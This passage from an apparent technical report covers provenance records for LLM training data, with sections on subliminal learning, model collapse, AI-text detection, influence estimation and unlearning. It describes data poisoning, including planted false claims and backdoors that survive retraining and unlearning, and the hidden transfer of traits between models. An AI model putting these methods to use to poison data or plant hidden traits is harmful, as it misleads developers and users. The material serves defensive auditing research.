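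*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces a language model's bad answer to training examples by comparing the model's internal representations. On 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned, the method identified the poisoned examples with nearly 100% precision, while methods based only on the model's gradients (the adjustments that each example would cause) did poorly. Souly and colleagues planted the same number of poisoned examples, 250, but a pretraining corpus contains many millions of documents rather than thousands of examples. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) compares several ways of tracing malicious code suggestions, some of which use a language model to judge whether particular training files contributed to the suggestion.

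All these methods need an observed failure, so they can't find a backdoor that nobody has triggered. They also trace a failure back only as far as the training example. Suppose a traceback from a false answer ends at w. A builder without a provenance record would delete w and leave the planted comment in the corpus. With the record, the builder can go back from w to d1, d2 and e, read them to see which one contains the false claim, and then follow the links forward from d2 to any other document that the model generated from it.

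## Recording model-generated data over repeated generations

Tracing a false claim back from w leads to the passages the model read (d1, d2 and e) and to m, which stands for the model itself. The passages have crawl records, but the model has its own training corpus, part of which other models probably wrote. A builder has to decide what to record each time a model generates a document, and how far to trace that model's history.

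### What to log when a model writes a document

| Item | Use |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, and the base model it came from | Finds everything one model wrote, or one family of models |
| The full prompt, including any text that the software adds | Shows what the model was asked to do |
| Identifiers of the pages it read | Link the document to its sources |
| Temperature, other sampling settings and random seed | Help to explain or repeat the output |
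| The filter, its version and the number of outputs it rejected | Shows how the surviving documents were chosen |

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) gives most of these details for an experiment in which models wrote lists of numbers. Each model received a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request) and a short list to continue with up to ten more numbers. The temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, was 1.0. Each model wrote 30,000 lists. The researchers discarded those in the wrong format, then reduced the rest to 10,000. A log should count these two losses separately, because only the first depends on the lists' content.

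Details that look trivial can change the result. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments and found that the random seed for generating the data mattered much more than the seed for training on it. The default system prompt, which told the model its name and maker, also mattered, and a log of only the builder's own instructions would omit it.

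Most of these items are the same across a batch, so a builder can store them once per batch. Each document then needs a 16-byte batch identifier, an 8-byte seed and a 16-byte link to each page the model read. With two pages per document, the log for a billion synthetic documents takes 56 GB.

### Why m should stay a single letter

In principle, a builder could replace m with the product of every document in the corpus m was trained on. As with the classifier f, setting any one of those documents to zero would then delete m and everything it generated.

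The expanded record would also be impractically large. If m trained on ten billion documents and generated one billion, each generated document would need a list of ten billion sources. At 16 bytes per source, these lists would take up 160 exabytes, about four million times the size of a ten-trillion-token corpus. Storing the list once, in a separate record for m, takes 160 GB, and each synthetic document then needs only a link to that record.

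The separate record should mark its links as "trained on", to distinguish them from the "read" links between w and its pages. If d2 turns out to be poison, a "read" link from w to d2 is a good reason to remove w, but a "trained on" link from m to d2 shows only that d2 was one of ten billion documents that might have affected m. Treating both kinds of link alike would make every synthetic document a descendant of nearly the whole web. If the developer of m has not published its corpus, provenance cannot be traced beyond m.

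### Provenance for records that loop

Database theory covers data that feeds back into itself. Datalog is a query language whose rules can use their own results. Two rules are enough to define descent: a document descends from each of its direct inputs, and from anything one of those inputs descends from.

Loops can make a provenance expression infinite. Suppose the government page c publishes a text, q, and the model m sometimes reproduces q after reading it. A record without dates would have to give q the annotation

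q = c + m·q

Repeatedly substituting the right-hand side for q produces the infinite sum c + m·c + m²·c + m³·c + ⋯. Green and colleagues allowed for this in 2007 by defining a fact's provenance as the sum over all its derivation trees, each of which shows one way to derive the fact from the inputs. Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* that this definition works in general only for ω-continuous semirings. In such a semiring, every growing sequence of partial sums has a least upper bound, and addition and multiplication preserve these bounds. Ordinary counts meet this condition only if infinity is included as a value. The corresponding general-purpose record is a power series, which is like a polynomial but can have infinitely many terms.

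An infinite count of copies is of little use to an auditor. A more practical requirement is that the calculation stops. The usual method starts every derived fact at 0 and applies the rules repeatedly until nothing changes. When c and m are both true, q becomes true in the first round and stays true, but when they are both counts of 1, q increases by 1 every round and the calculation never stops.

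The two cases differ in a property called stability. A semiring is p-stable if, for every value u, adding the next power of u to 1 + u + u² + … + uᵖ doesn't change the sum. The 2021 paper *Convergence of Datalog over (Pre-) Semirings* gives the counts as an example of a semiring that is not stable and classes the tropical semiring as 0-stable. In a 0-stable semiring, also called absorptive, 1 + u = 1, so c + m·c = c and the infinite sum for q reduces to its first term.

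The number of rounds is also modest. Frisk, Im and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal Convergence of Iterative Methods for Datalog°* that a recursive query with n derived facts settles within (2p + 2)n rounds over any p-stable commutative semiring. The first general bound, from earlier work, grew exponentially with n. For rules that use at most one derived fact at a time, such as the two for descent, the new bound is (2p + 1)n. With an absorptive semiring, finding which of 1,000 models descend from a given source therefore takes at most 1,000 rounds.

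Storage is manageable too, as long as the record stores common parts only once. Suppose each of ten generations has ten models, and each model trains on output from all ten models in the previous generation. Each model in the last generation then has a billion chains of descent back to the first, but the graph has only 900 links. In *Circuits and Formulas for Datalog over Semirings*, Fan, Koutris and Roy (2025) prove that a layered graph like this has a circuit whose size grows only in proportion to the graph. For Datalog in general, they cite a theorem by Deutch and colleagues that a circuit of polynomial size always exists over an absorptive semiring, whereas some provenance expressions written without sharing grow faster than any polynomial.

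Some systems avoid infinite records by keeping fewer derivations. Bourgaux and colleagues describe the Datalog engine Soufflé, which stores only derivation trees of the smallest depth, and also define a version that excludes any tree in which a fact helps to derive itself. Either choice leaves just c as the record for q. This record is enough for a deletion test but, like a minimal witness, it omits the fact that m also produced the text.

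If every model version has its own letter and date, the provenance graph of a training corpus has no loops and every expression in it is finite. A model cannot train on text that it has not yet written, so the first version of m reads q and writes a copy, and only a later version trains on that copy. Loops appear when a record is too coarse, for instance when a dataset's description names a model family without a version.

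On-policy distillation makes model versions awkward to define. A student model writes text, a teacher model scores each word, and the student changes slightly before it writes the next batch, so a run with thousands of updates has thousands of versions of the student. Giving the whole run one letter creates a loop, but the loop can still be evaluated in any absorptive semiring.

### Counting model calls

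An auditor may want to know how many times models have rewritten a document. The tropical semiring can count this. It is also called min-plus, because + takes the smaller value and · adds. If every page is set to 0 and every model to 1, then x = a + b has the value 0 and w = m·d·e has the value 1.

Suppose a later model, m2, rewrites w together with the government page c, producing a document z. The polynomial for z is m2·m·c·d·e, and its value is 2, one for each model call. Suppose also that m rewrites d, m2 separately rewrites c and e together, and a script joins the two results into a document j. The polynomial for j is the same as for z, but no text in j has been through more than one model.

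| Document | Polynomial | Model calls | Longest chain of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | m·d·e | 1 | 1 |
| z, where m2 rewrote m's output | m2·m·c·d·e | 2 | 2 |
| j, where a script joined two separate rewrites | m2·m·c·d·e | 2 | 1 |

The longest chain matters because errors can build up from one rewrite to the next. No choice of semiring can recover the longest chain from the polynomial, since multiplication ignores order and both documents have the same expression. Replacing the sum with a maximum doesn't help, because z would then get the value 1.

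The remedy is an extra operation, s, which adds 1 to its input. At each model call, the circuit takes the maximum over the pages the model read and then applies s once. For a plain join, it takes only the maximum. This gives s(max(s(max(d, e)), c)) = 2 for z and max(s(d), s(max(c, e))) = 1 for j. The operation still works with alternatives, because adding 1 to the smaller of two numbers gives the same result as adding 1 to both and taking the smaller. But the stored circuit has to mark which products are model calls, and multiplying everything out loses those marks.

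Both counts are lower bounds. A crawled page starts at 0 because there is no record of a model writing it, but a model may have written it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter can remove a synthetic document with a visible fault, such as a false claim carried over from a planted comment, but in subliminal learning the text has no visible fault. Cloud and colleagues first reported subliminal learning, and van der Weijden and colleagues reproduced it with models that anyone can download.

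The experiment has four steps:

1. A system prompt gives a teacher model a trait, such as a love of owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of numbers, and a filter discards anything except numbers.
3. A student, which starts as a copy of the same model without the prompt, trains on the lists.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal and compare it with a control student, which trained on lists from a teacher without the trait.

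The trait often passes to the student. In the reproduction, a Qwen control student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 0.06% of answers, while the student of a teacher that favoured Trump did so in about 78%. The lists themselves show little sign of the trait. A simple classifier trained to tell the lists of a teacher that favoured pandas from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

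The effect varied widely by model, type of data and animal. It was smaller in Gemma than in Qwen, and Ministral showed almost none. Chess moves carried traits less well than numbers. For a few animals, including the elephant and the dog, Qwen named the animal less often after training on its own number lists.

Skills can pass between models in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that was better at counting letters wrote answers to general instructions. A student built on the same model gained 16.8 percentage points in letter-counting accuracy after training on those answers, while a control student stayed at the original model's level, scoring 26.6%. In another version of the experiment, the gain was 32.5 points. A student from a different model family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control, although direct training on letter counting raised its accuracy to 80.9%.

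Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Most experiments use LoRA, a training method that leaves the model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on whose size depends on its rank. Nief and colleagues found that transfer peaked at a middle rank and vanished when they trained all the weights, so they called the effect an artefact of LoRA. Transfer also depended on the system prompt. A student trained with Qwen's default system prompt named the wolf in 50.4% of answers under the same prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the 8.9% baseline.

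Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every rank. The peak disappeared, and transfer fell as the rank rose. With 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully trained student did so 3% of the time. More lists strengthened the transfer, but repeating the same lists did not, and full training needed far more data than a small add-on. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did get transfer with full training in a small model, Pythia-160M. "Artefact" is therefore too strong a word, though the effect is still weak under many ordinary settings.

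Tang and colleagues also varied what the teacher and student had in common, over thousands of training runs. They counted the runs in which the student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
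| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even the last row has 774 such runs, where chance would rarely give more than 229. The teacher and student therefore don't need to share a model, but sharing one makes a large difference. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the system prompt shifts the teacher's internal activity in a certain direction, and that the student learns a similar shift because it helps predict the teacher's output. Much of that direction is specific to one model, so it helps a different model less.

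The log should therefore name the base model as well as the version, so that a developer about to train a model can find the synthetic documents that came from the same base, where the risk is greatest. The teacher's training data is also worth recording. When Tang and colleagues moved the statements of a preference from the end of the teacher's training documents to the start, the teacher stayed about as biased but passed on much less of the bias. Measuring the teacher's preference would not have revealed this drop in transmission.

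A model that only selects text can also pass on a trait. Feng and colleagues describe a method that selects pairs of answers from an existing dataset, choosing those that a biased model's system prompt best explains. Student models trained on those pairs acquire the bias. A document that a model chose therefore needs that model's letter, just as a filtered page needs the classifier's letter f.

Each student in these experiments trained on data that a single teacher had written or selected. A pretraining corpus mixes the output of many models with human text, and the experiments do not show how much of a trait would survive that mixing.

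### When repeated training degrades a model

Subliminal learning takes one round of training, whereas model collapse is a decline over many rounds, as models train on the output of earlier models and lose the rare parts of the original data.

Shumailov and colleagues established the basic result for a model that trains each time only on its predecessor's output. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates it for a simple model, a bell curve fitted each time to a finite sample from the previous curve. The samples tend to miss extreme values and nothing restores them, so over enough rounds the width of the curve shrinks to zero.

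Gerstgrasser and colleagues then showed for linear models that keeping the original data and adding each round's output to it prevents the collapse. For the bell curve, a formula that Qiao and colleagues take from later work gives the expected variance after endless rounds as a fixed share of the original:

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

Here n is the number of samples added in each round. With 100 samples, the curve keeps 98% of its variance.

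Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, consider many models that train on one another's output, and draw an arrow from each source to every model that learns from it. A stable source is either natural data or a model that nobody retrains. Under their assumptions, a model collapses if and only if no stable source can reach it along the arrows, or it receives data, directly or through other models, from a model that no stable source can reach.

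In one of their examples, three models train only on each other, and a fourth trains on human text plus the output of one of the three. The fourth model collapses too, even if human text makes up most of its training data. But a model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if the models supplying that text draw only on stable sources. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, call collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, but this result shows that their claim is too broad.

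The theorem covers linear regression and a broad class of other statistical estimators over an unlimited number of generations. It defines collapse as unbounded growth in error relative to training on the same amount of natural data. Real language models have been trained through only a few generations, so the theorem is more useful for identifying risky arrangements than for predicting when a model will get worse.

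To apply the test, a builder has to merge the versions of each model into one node of the derivation graph and keep only the arrows that recur in every round, because Wu and colleagues assume that each source keeps supplying at least a fixed share of the data. Without this step, every model would pass, since every chain in the loop-free graph of dated versions eventually starts from a stable source. A builder can merge dated versions at any time but can't recover the versions from a record that names only model families.

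Qiao and colleagues examine selection, which many researchers recommend as a safeguard. Repeated training could stay stable if a perfect judge removed the bad synthetic samples, but a judge with narrow criteria causes collapse again, even when the original data stays in the pool. Their example is a hospital that checks synthetic patient records against its own patients and therefore discards realistic records of conditions it rarely sees. In the bell-curve model, the average moves to the judge's ideal and the variance falls towards zero. Pooling summaries from several institutions reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments. The proof assumes a single fixed ideal. Quality filters for web text are more varied, but they also favour text that resembles their reference examples.

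| Condition | What a builder needs in order to check it |
|---|---|
| Human text stays in the mixture in every round | A record of whether a person or a model wrote each document |
| No closed loop of models feeds the corpus | The training sources of every model that wrote part of it, including other developers' models |
| The filter's idea of good text is broad | The filter's version and its reference examples |
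| Rare words and phrases are not disappearing | Only the text of successive corpora |

The second condition is the hardest to check because it depends on records that other developers hold. The last condition can be checked without provenance records, but it detects a decline only after it has begun. Xie and Hu list a falling number of distinct phrases as a warning sign. They also note that low sampling temperatures remove rare wordings from the output, which is another reason to log the sampling settings.

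### Web pages with no record

A builder can log the documents its own models write, but crawled pages come with no such log. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl archives going back to January 2019, counting only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. The share was 29.5% on .com addresses but about 6% on .edu and .gov. Filtering and deduplication change the mix of pages, so the share in a finished corpus could be higher or lower.

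Detectors of AI text make two kinds of error. They flag some human pages, and they miss some AI pages. If a detector flags a share F of all pages, catches a share s of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share r of the human ones, the true share of AI pages is

P = (F − r) / (s − r)

To measure r, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on archives from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web, and counted every flag as a mistake. Their main detector's threshold was meant to flag 1% of human text, but it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages (English plus another language), perhaps because site templates set it off. As a check, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two. To measure s, they used collections of text with known authorship. The main detector caught about 72% of fully AI-written texts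 in English and 36% of those in other languages.

The full statistical model applies this correction separately to pages of different languages, lengths, types of address and positions in the web's network of links, then weights each group by its number of pages. It also uses a second detector for English pages. The 95% interval for the overall share, which accounts for uncertainty about the error rates, is 22.9% to 24.4%. The two detectors tend to miss the same AI pages, which probably makes the estimate slightly too low.

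A good estimate of the total doesn't reveal which pages a model wrote. A rough calculation with the main detector's average error rates, and the study's estimates of the AI share in each group, shows what would happen to 1,000 pages:

| Pages | AI pages flagged | AI pages missed | Human pages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only (32.8% AI) | 236 | 92 | 30 |
| Bilingual (20.2% AI) | 145 | 57 | 227 |

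About 11% of the flags on English pages and 61% of those on bilingual pages would be wrong. Because these error rates are known, the total can be corrected, but the individual wrong flags can't be identified. A builder who deleted every flagged bilingual page would remove more human text than AI text. Even a correct flag leaves most of the log blank, since it doesn't identify the model, the prompt or the source pages. It also doesn't distinguish a page that a model wrote from one that a person wrote and a model polished.

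Another option is to judge a whole batch of text at once. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) compares a batch with older human text on three measures: the variety of its vocabulary, how quickly the frequencies of rare phrases fall off, and how much its predictability differs across three small language models. Averaging over many documents evens out the errors on single ones. The tests were small and in English, and training on the contaminated text caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so they could not show whether removing it would restore accuracy. Myakala and colleagues also point out that the advice to keep real data in the mixture assumes that somebody can tell it from synthetic data.

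A detector's score is still worth storing with the crawl record, along with the detector's version, as evidence that a better detector may later overrule. The score should not become a factor in the page's polynomial, where it would look like a recorded fact. Crawl dates are stronger evidence. If a page's extracted text has the same hash as text extracted with the same tool and version from a page fetched before 2022, it almost certainly predates the spread of language models, even if the copy in the corpus is recent. RefinedGAW's history of copies would support this check. The check can rule out model generation only for old text, and a new page without a match may have been written by a person or a model.

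## Following the record into the trained model

A provenance record can follow a document as far as the training window that contains it. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Each step changes the weights left by the previous step so that the model predicts the next few documents slightly better. After one pass through the example corpus, every weight depends on x, c, d, e and w, and so does every answer the model gives.

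The lineage of any answer is therefore {a, b, c, d, e, m}. This is correct but uninformative, because it is the same for every answer and, for a real corpus, lists billions of pages. A polynomial is no more informative. As with m, if the record multiplies together every document the model trained on, setting d to zero deletes the model, even though a developer could still have trained one without the forum page. The weights don't help either because, as Hohensinner and colleagues point out, they do not link back to the training data.

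### Presence, repetition and influence

Suppose a developer trains a new model on the corpus, and the new model tells a user the false claim that the stranger planted in comment d2. The corpus record shows that the training set included both d2 and w, which model m made from d2. Comparing texts shows whether the answer repeats either of them. Neither check shows whether the answer would have been different without d2, because nobody has trained a model without it.

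Whether a model can repeat a document and whether training on that document changed its output are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A sentence about the boiling point of water appears on thousands of pages, so a model may repeat one page's wording exactly and yet give the same answer if that page is left out of training. In subliminal learning, training on lists of numbers changed which animal a model named as its favourite, even though the lists didn't mention any animals.

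*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives the example of an artist whose work is in the training data of a model that later generates something similar. To find out whether the artist's work caused the resemblance, we need to know how likely the model would have been to produce the same thing without it. This test takes little compute for text in a prompt, where Lin and colleagues delete sentences and ask the model again. Testing the effect of training data requires a new training run each time, unless somebody can predict the result.

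### Where the algebra passes through training

For simple models, provenance can make that prediction. Wu, Tannen and Davidson (2020), in *PrIU*, attach source variables to the rows of a training set and carry them through the arithmetic of regression. They rely on earlier work that extends provenance polynomials to matrices, with a rule for multiplying annotated matrices A and B:

(p∗A)(q∗B) = (p·q)∗(AB)

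Here p∗A means the matrix A annotated with p. As a small example, suppose an engineer wants to predict a page's quality rating R from one measured feature F, using the formula R = θF. Three pages have known ratings:

| Page | F | R | F² | F·R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| d | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| e | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The best slope θ, by least squares, is the sum of the last column divided by the sum of the column before it, or 9/6 = 1.5. The method finds the slope without d as follows:

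1. Annotate both sums. The sum of F² becomes c²∗1 + d²∗1 + e²∗4, and the sum of F·R becomes c²∗1 + d²∗4 + e²∗4. Each letter is squared because each term uses the page's row twice.
2. Train by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and repeatedly moves θ towards a better fit. Each step needs only the current θ, the two sums and the number of pages. With a learning rate of 0.15 and a first guess of 0, θ goes to 0.9, then 1.26, and approaches 1.5.
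3. Store the sums.
4. To delete d, set its letter to zero and the others to 1. Both sums become 5.
5. Repeat the steps with the new sums. Now θ goes to 0.75, then 0.94, and approaches 1, the slope that retraining on c and e would give.

Setting d to zero no longer deletes the model. The sums add the pages' contributions, so only the terms that contain d disappear.

Multiplying everything out would still be a mistake. After ten steps, the expression for θ in this example has 285 terms. Wu and colleagues proved that the annotated expression may never converge, even when the model's parameters do. It does converge, on average, if p·p = p. This rule ignores how many times a step used the same example, but it doesn't change the result of a deletion test.

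Training a logistic regression model, which predicts categories, involves a curve that addition and multiplication can't express, so PrIU replaces the curve with a million short straight pieces.

When few examples were deleted, updating the model was up to about 100 times faster than retraining for linear regression and 23 times faster for logistic regression. The speed-up was 2.6-fold on CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 3,072 features each, and only 10% on RCV1, a collection of news stories whose features are mostly zero. These figures exclude the time spent collecting provenance during the first training run. Even after 20% of the examples were deleted, the updated models had the same validation accuracy as retrained ones. Matching accuracy is weak evidence on one two-class dataset, where both models scored 53%, but the updated parameters were also close to the retrained ones.

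In linear regression, the contributions of c and e to the two sums don't depend on θ, so they stay valid when d is removed. In a deep network, each document's contribution to a step depends on the current weights, through many layers of non-linear functions. Removing d changes the weights after one step, which changes what c and e contribute to the next, so the stored values no longer apply. Memory is also a problem, since PrIU already used 34 times as much as retraining on CIFAR-10, with about 30,000 parameters. Wu and colleagues left deep networks to future work.

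*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a builder has to give up to keep deletion this simple. Its models consist of fixed features, chosen before any data arrives, followed by steps with exact formulas. To delete an image, the method subtracts it from stored sums and rechecks the few choices that might change. The result matched retraining for all 2,400 requests, up to rounding error. With hand-designed features, the model classified only 49% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Features from a pretrained network raised that to 98%, but the guarantee then didn't cover the data used to train that network.

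Gunn's method comes closer to provenance algebra for real training. A training run is a very long sequence of additions, multiplications and a few other functions, so it can run on polynomials instead of numbers, much as a query can run on annotations. Giving each example its own variable would make the polynomials far too large, since a trillion examples have about 10²⁴ ordered pairs. Gunn instead gives each example a random multiple of a single variable z and drops high powers of z. Several such runs together provide enough information to estimate the effect of removing any small set of examples.

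The estimate can be as accurate as the user likes if the effects of combinations of examples shrink fast enough as the combinations grow. Gunn tested this condition only on microgpt, a miniature language model. Halving the error takes about four times the computation. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.1 would require about 100 training runs. According to Gunn, no existing method can predict the effect of deletions on real AI training to arbitrary accuracy.

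### Matching answers against the corpus

Checking for repetition is much easier. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a public tool that compares a model's answer with its entire training data, 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest model it supports. It works in five steps:

1. Find every passage of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, keeping only the longest version of each and staying within a sentence.
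2. Keep the passages least likely to occur by chance, judging by how common their tokens are. The number kept is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents that contain each passage, picking at random if there are more.
4. Merge overlapping passages, and merge extracts from the same document.
5. Rank the documents by how well their words match the whole conversation.

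The search is fast because the index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given point in the answer, the program looks up where the text from that point would fall in the list and checks the entries on either side. The search took 4.46 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens, on a machine with 64 processor cores and 40 terabytes of fast disk.

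OLMoTrace's output resembles where-provenance because it links each passage to places in the corpus with the same text. But OLMoTrace only finds equal text, while where-provenance records the copying a query did. Glavic and Miller criticised the same weakness in DBNotes, which can trace a value to rows the query never used. Liu and colleagues warn that the matched documents should not be read as causes of the answer, or even as evidence for it.

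Rewording also defeats the search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a preliminary test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on pieces of seven tokens, but scored 30 to 45 points lower on pieces longer than 15 tokens. The score measures how near the top of the list the true source appears. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many files share.

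Matching is still useful when combined with the corpus record. If the model repeats the false claim in the words of w, the tool finds w, and the record leads from w to the planted comment.

### Estimating influence

Influence methods try to predict the result of retraining. They give every training example a weight of 1 in the training calculation and ask how fast the model's loss on an answer (a measure of how unlikely the model finds it) would change if that weight changed slightly. This rate is the example's influence. The predicted change in loss from removing a set of examples is then

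Δ(S) ≈ −(sum of the influences of the examples in S)

Researchers test a method by retraining the model many times, leaving out a different random set of training examples each time, and comparing the predicted changes with the real ones. The usual score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the sets in the right order and about 0 if they are no better than chance.

The scores were low for years, until *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) raised them by working backwards through the whole training run to compute the influence exactly. The study also held the starting weights and the order of the data constant, because training twice on the same data otherwise produces two different models, and no record of the data can explain the difference. For each answer, the method takes three to five times as much computation as training.

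Two papers describe methods intended to use fewer computing resources. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) present SPELL, which measures combinations of answers in one backward pass and estimates the individual influences from them. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) store a compressed gradient for each training example so that they can answer later questions without going through training again.

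| Method | Model | Removed | Rank correlation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions | Random 1% | 0.97 | 3 to 5 training runs per answer |
| Exact influence, as in MAGIC | 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages | Random 1% | 0.995 | One backward pass through training per answer |
| SPELL | Same | Random 1% | 0.55 | 100 backward passes for 500 answers |
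| SPELL | Same | Random 1% | 0.39 | 50 backward passes for 500 answers |
| LoRIF | GPT2-small, 124 million parameters | Random subsets | 0.34 | 511 GiB of stored gradients |
| LoRIF | GPT2-small, on 1,024 examples | One example at a time | 0.40 | Not comparable |

The tests differ in their details, so small gaps between rows mean little. But the gap between exact methods and methods that use little compute is large. On Gemma-2B, the older methods that Ilyas and Engstrom tried did no better than guessing.

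The near-perfect scores come from fine-tuning tests that removed small random portions of the training data, and accuracy falls as more is removed. The method also needs training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which ordinary training often doesn't do. One workaround is to treat the first few hundred steps as fixed, but then the method can't measure the influence of the documents used in those steps.

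Random deletions are also a poor model of what an auditor wants to delete. Gunn points out that they may not represent the removal of many closely related examples. Suppose the corpus kept the encyclopedia article a and its mirror b as separate documents, and the model could learn a fact from either one. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero. Adding these influences predicts that removing both will also change nothing, but the model would lose the fact. A sum of separate influences can't represent "either a or b", which is what + means in a provenance polynomial. Gunn's method can, because it keeps terms for pairs of examples. With any other method, the investigator can use the corpus record to find the related documents and remove them together in a retraining test.

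Some tests remove chosen examples. *DATE-LM* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted false facts in training data, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. For each fact, they removed the ten examples that each attribution method ranked highest, then retrained the model. It repeated the false facts less often when attribution methods chose the examples than when simpler baseline methods did. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026), researchers removed the top 20, 50 or 100 examples for four test passages and retrained from scratch, to check a measure that needs less computation. Finding a planted source is a different task from predicting the effect of an arbitrary deletion, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) lists them as separate kinds of evaluation.

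The evidence is weaker for large models. Li and colleagues ran LoRIF on models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. Retraining either one repeatedly would have taken too much compute, so they measured how much one extra training step on the retrieved examples raised the probability of the answer. A rise shows that the examples push the model towards the answer, but not that the model would have answered differently without them.

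The test on a 70-billion-parameter model covered 3.8 million fine-tuning examples, and the most accurate version stored 1,335 GiB of gradients, or about 377 kilobytes per example. At that rate, a corpus of ten billion documents would need about 3.8 petabytes, more than a thousand times the 3.4 terabytes estimated for the whole provenance record. Li and colleagues leave tests on full pretraining corpora to future work.

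### Deleting from the corpus and deleting from the model

After training, setting d2 to zero still gives the correct list of documents to remove from the corpus: the comment and w. But it doesn't change the model's weights, so the model may keep repeating the false claim.

Retraining without those documents is the surest remedy, as long as the list is complete. Bhattacharjee and colleagues planted a backdoor in an image classifier and assumed that the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned images. When they retrained the classifier without those images, the backdoor still worked 76% to 100% of the time. Provenance records can help complete the list by identifying copies and rewrites of a known bad source.

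A developer who saved copies of the weights during training can restart from the last copy made before a deleted document first appeared in training. A fixed data order like the one in *OPEN-1B* makes that point easy to find. Restarting there avoids repeating half the run, on average, when there is one document at a random position. But if 250 planted documents are scattered at random, the first appears after an average of 0.4% of the run, so the developer has to repeat nearly all of it.

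Unlearning methods try to avoid retraining by changing the finished model. One method in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study edits a single layer to remove the directions in which poisoned and clean images differ most. When 10% of the poisoned images were known, it cut the backdoor's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, far better than retraining based on the same incomplete list. But the earlier layers still contained the trigger, and the backdoor came back after one to ten further training steps, in one case after a single step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images.

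Bhattacharjee and colleagues also proved that no test of a model's outputs can show that the model has forgotten something. For any model, one can build another that gives identical outputs but still holds all the old information in a hidden layer, connected to the output by weights of zero. They recommend comparing the model's hidden layers with those of models retrained without the data. This requires retraining several models, so it is a way to evaluate an unlearning method on small models before relying on it for a large one.

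Even an exact deletion can reveal which records it removed. In tests on small models built to overfit, an attacker with copies of the model from before and after an exact deletion could usually identify the deleted records, with a score of 0.89 to 0.98 where 0.5 is chance. A developer who has already released the weights can't prevent that comparison.

These unlearning experiments used image models. For language models, Hohensinner and colleagues found in January 2026 that there was still no general way to erase somebody's data from a model after training. A builder who deletes a document should therefore use the record's "trained on" links to list every model trained on it, and keep the document on a list of those to leave out of the next full training run.

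## Publishing the record: documentation standards and disclosure laws

An outsider can follow a developer's "trained on" links only if the developer publishes them. Developers usually publish something coarser, such as a prose description of each dataset, a file of structured metadata or a legally required summary. To compare these, suppose a reader has only the published record of the example corpus and wants to know which pages x came from, whether x would survive without the encyclopedia article, and which model wrote w from which pages.

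### Descriptions of whole datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed that every dataset come with written answers to standard questions about its purpose, contents, collection, cleaning and suitable uses. Data cards are a more compact form of the same idea. A careful datasheet for the example corpus would explain that the builder merged identical pages and had a model rewrite others, but it wouldn't mention x or w. *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD* (Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira, 2026) describes the same limit in data cards for images, which summarize a dataset but don't give the history of any single item.

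Vonderhaar and colleagues propose writing each image's history into the image file. In their example, a generated picture of two dogs in a park has the model's version, the prompt and the random seed stored in its file. The record stays with the picture, although software that re-saves or converts the file may remove it. A text document has no built-in place for this information, but the corpus can store it in extra columns in the document's row. Vonderhaar and colleagues expect the amount of data to become a problem with hundreds of thousands of images. A corpus with billions of documents would have to store the prompt and the model's version once per batch.

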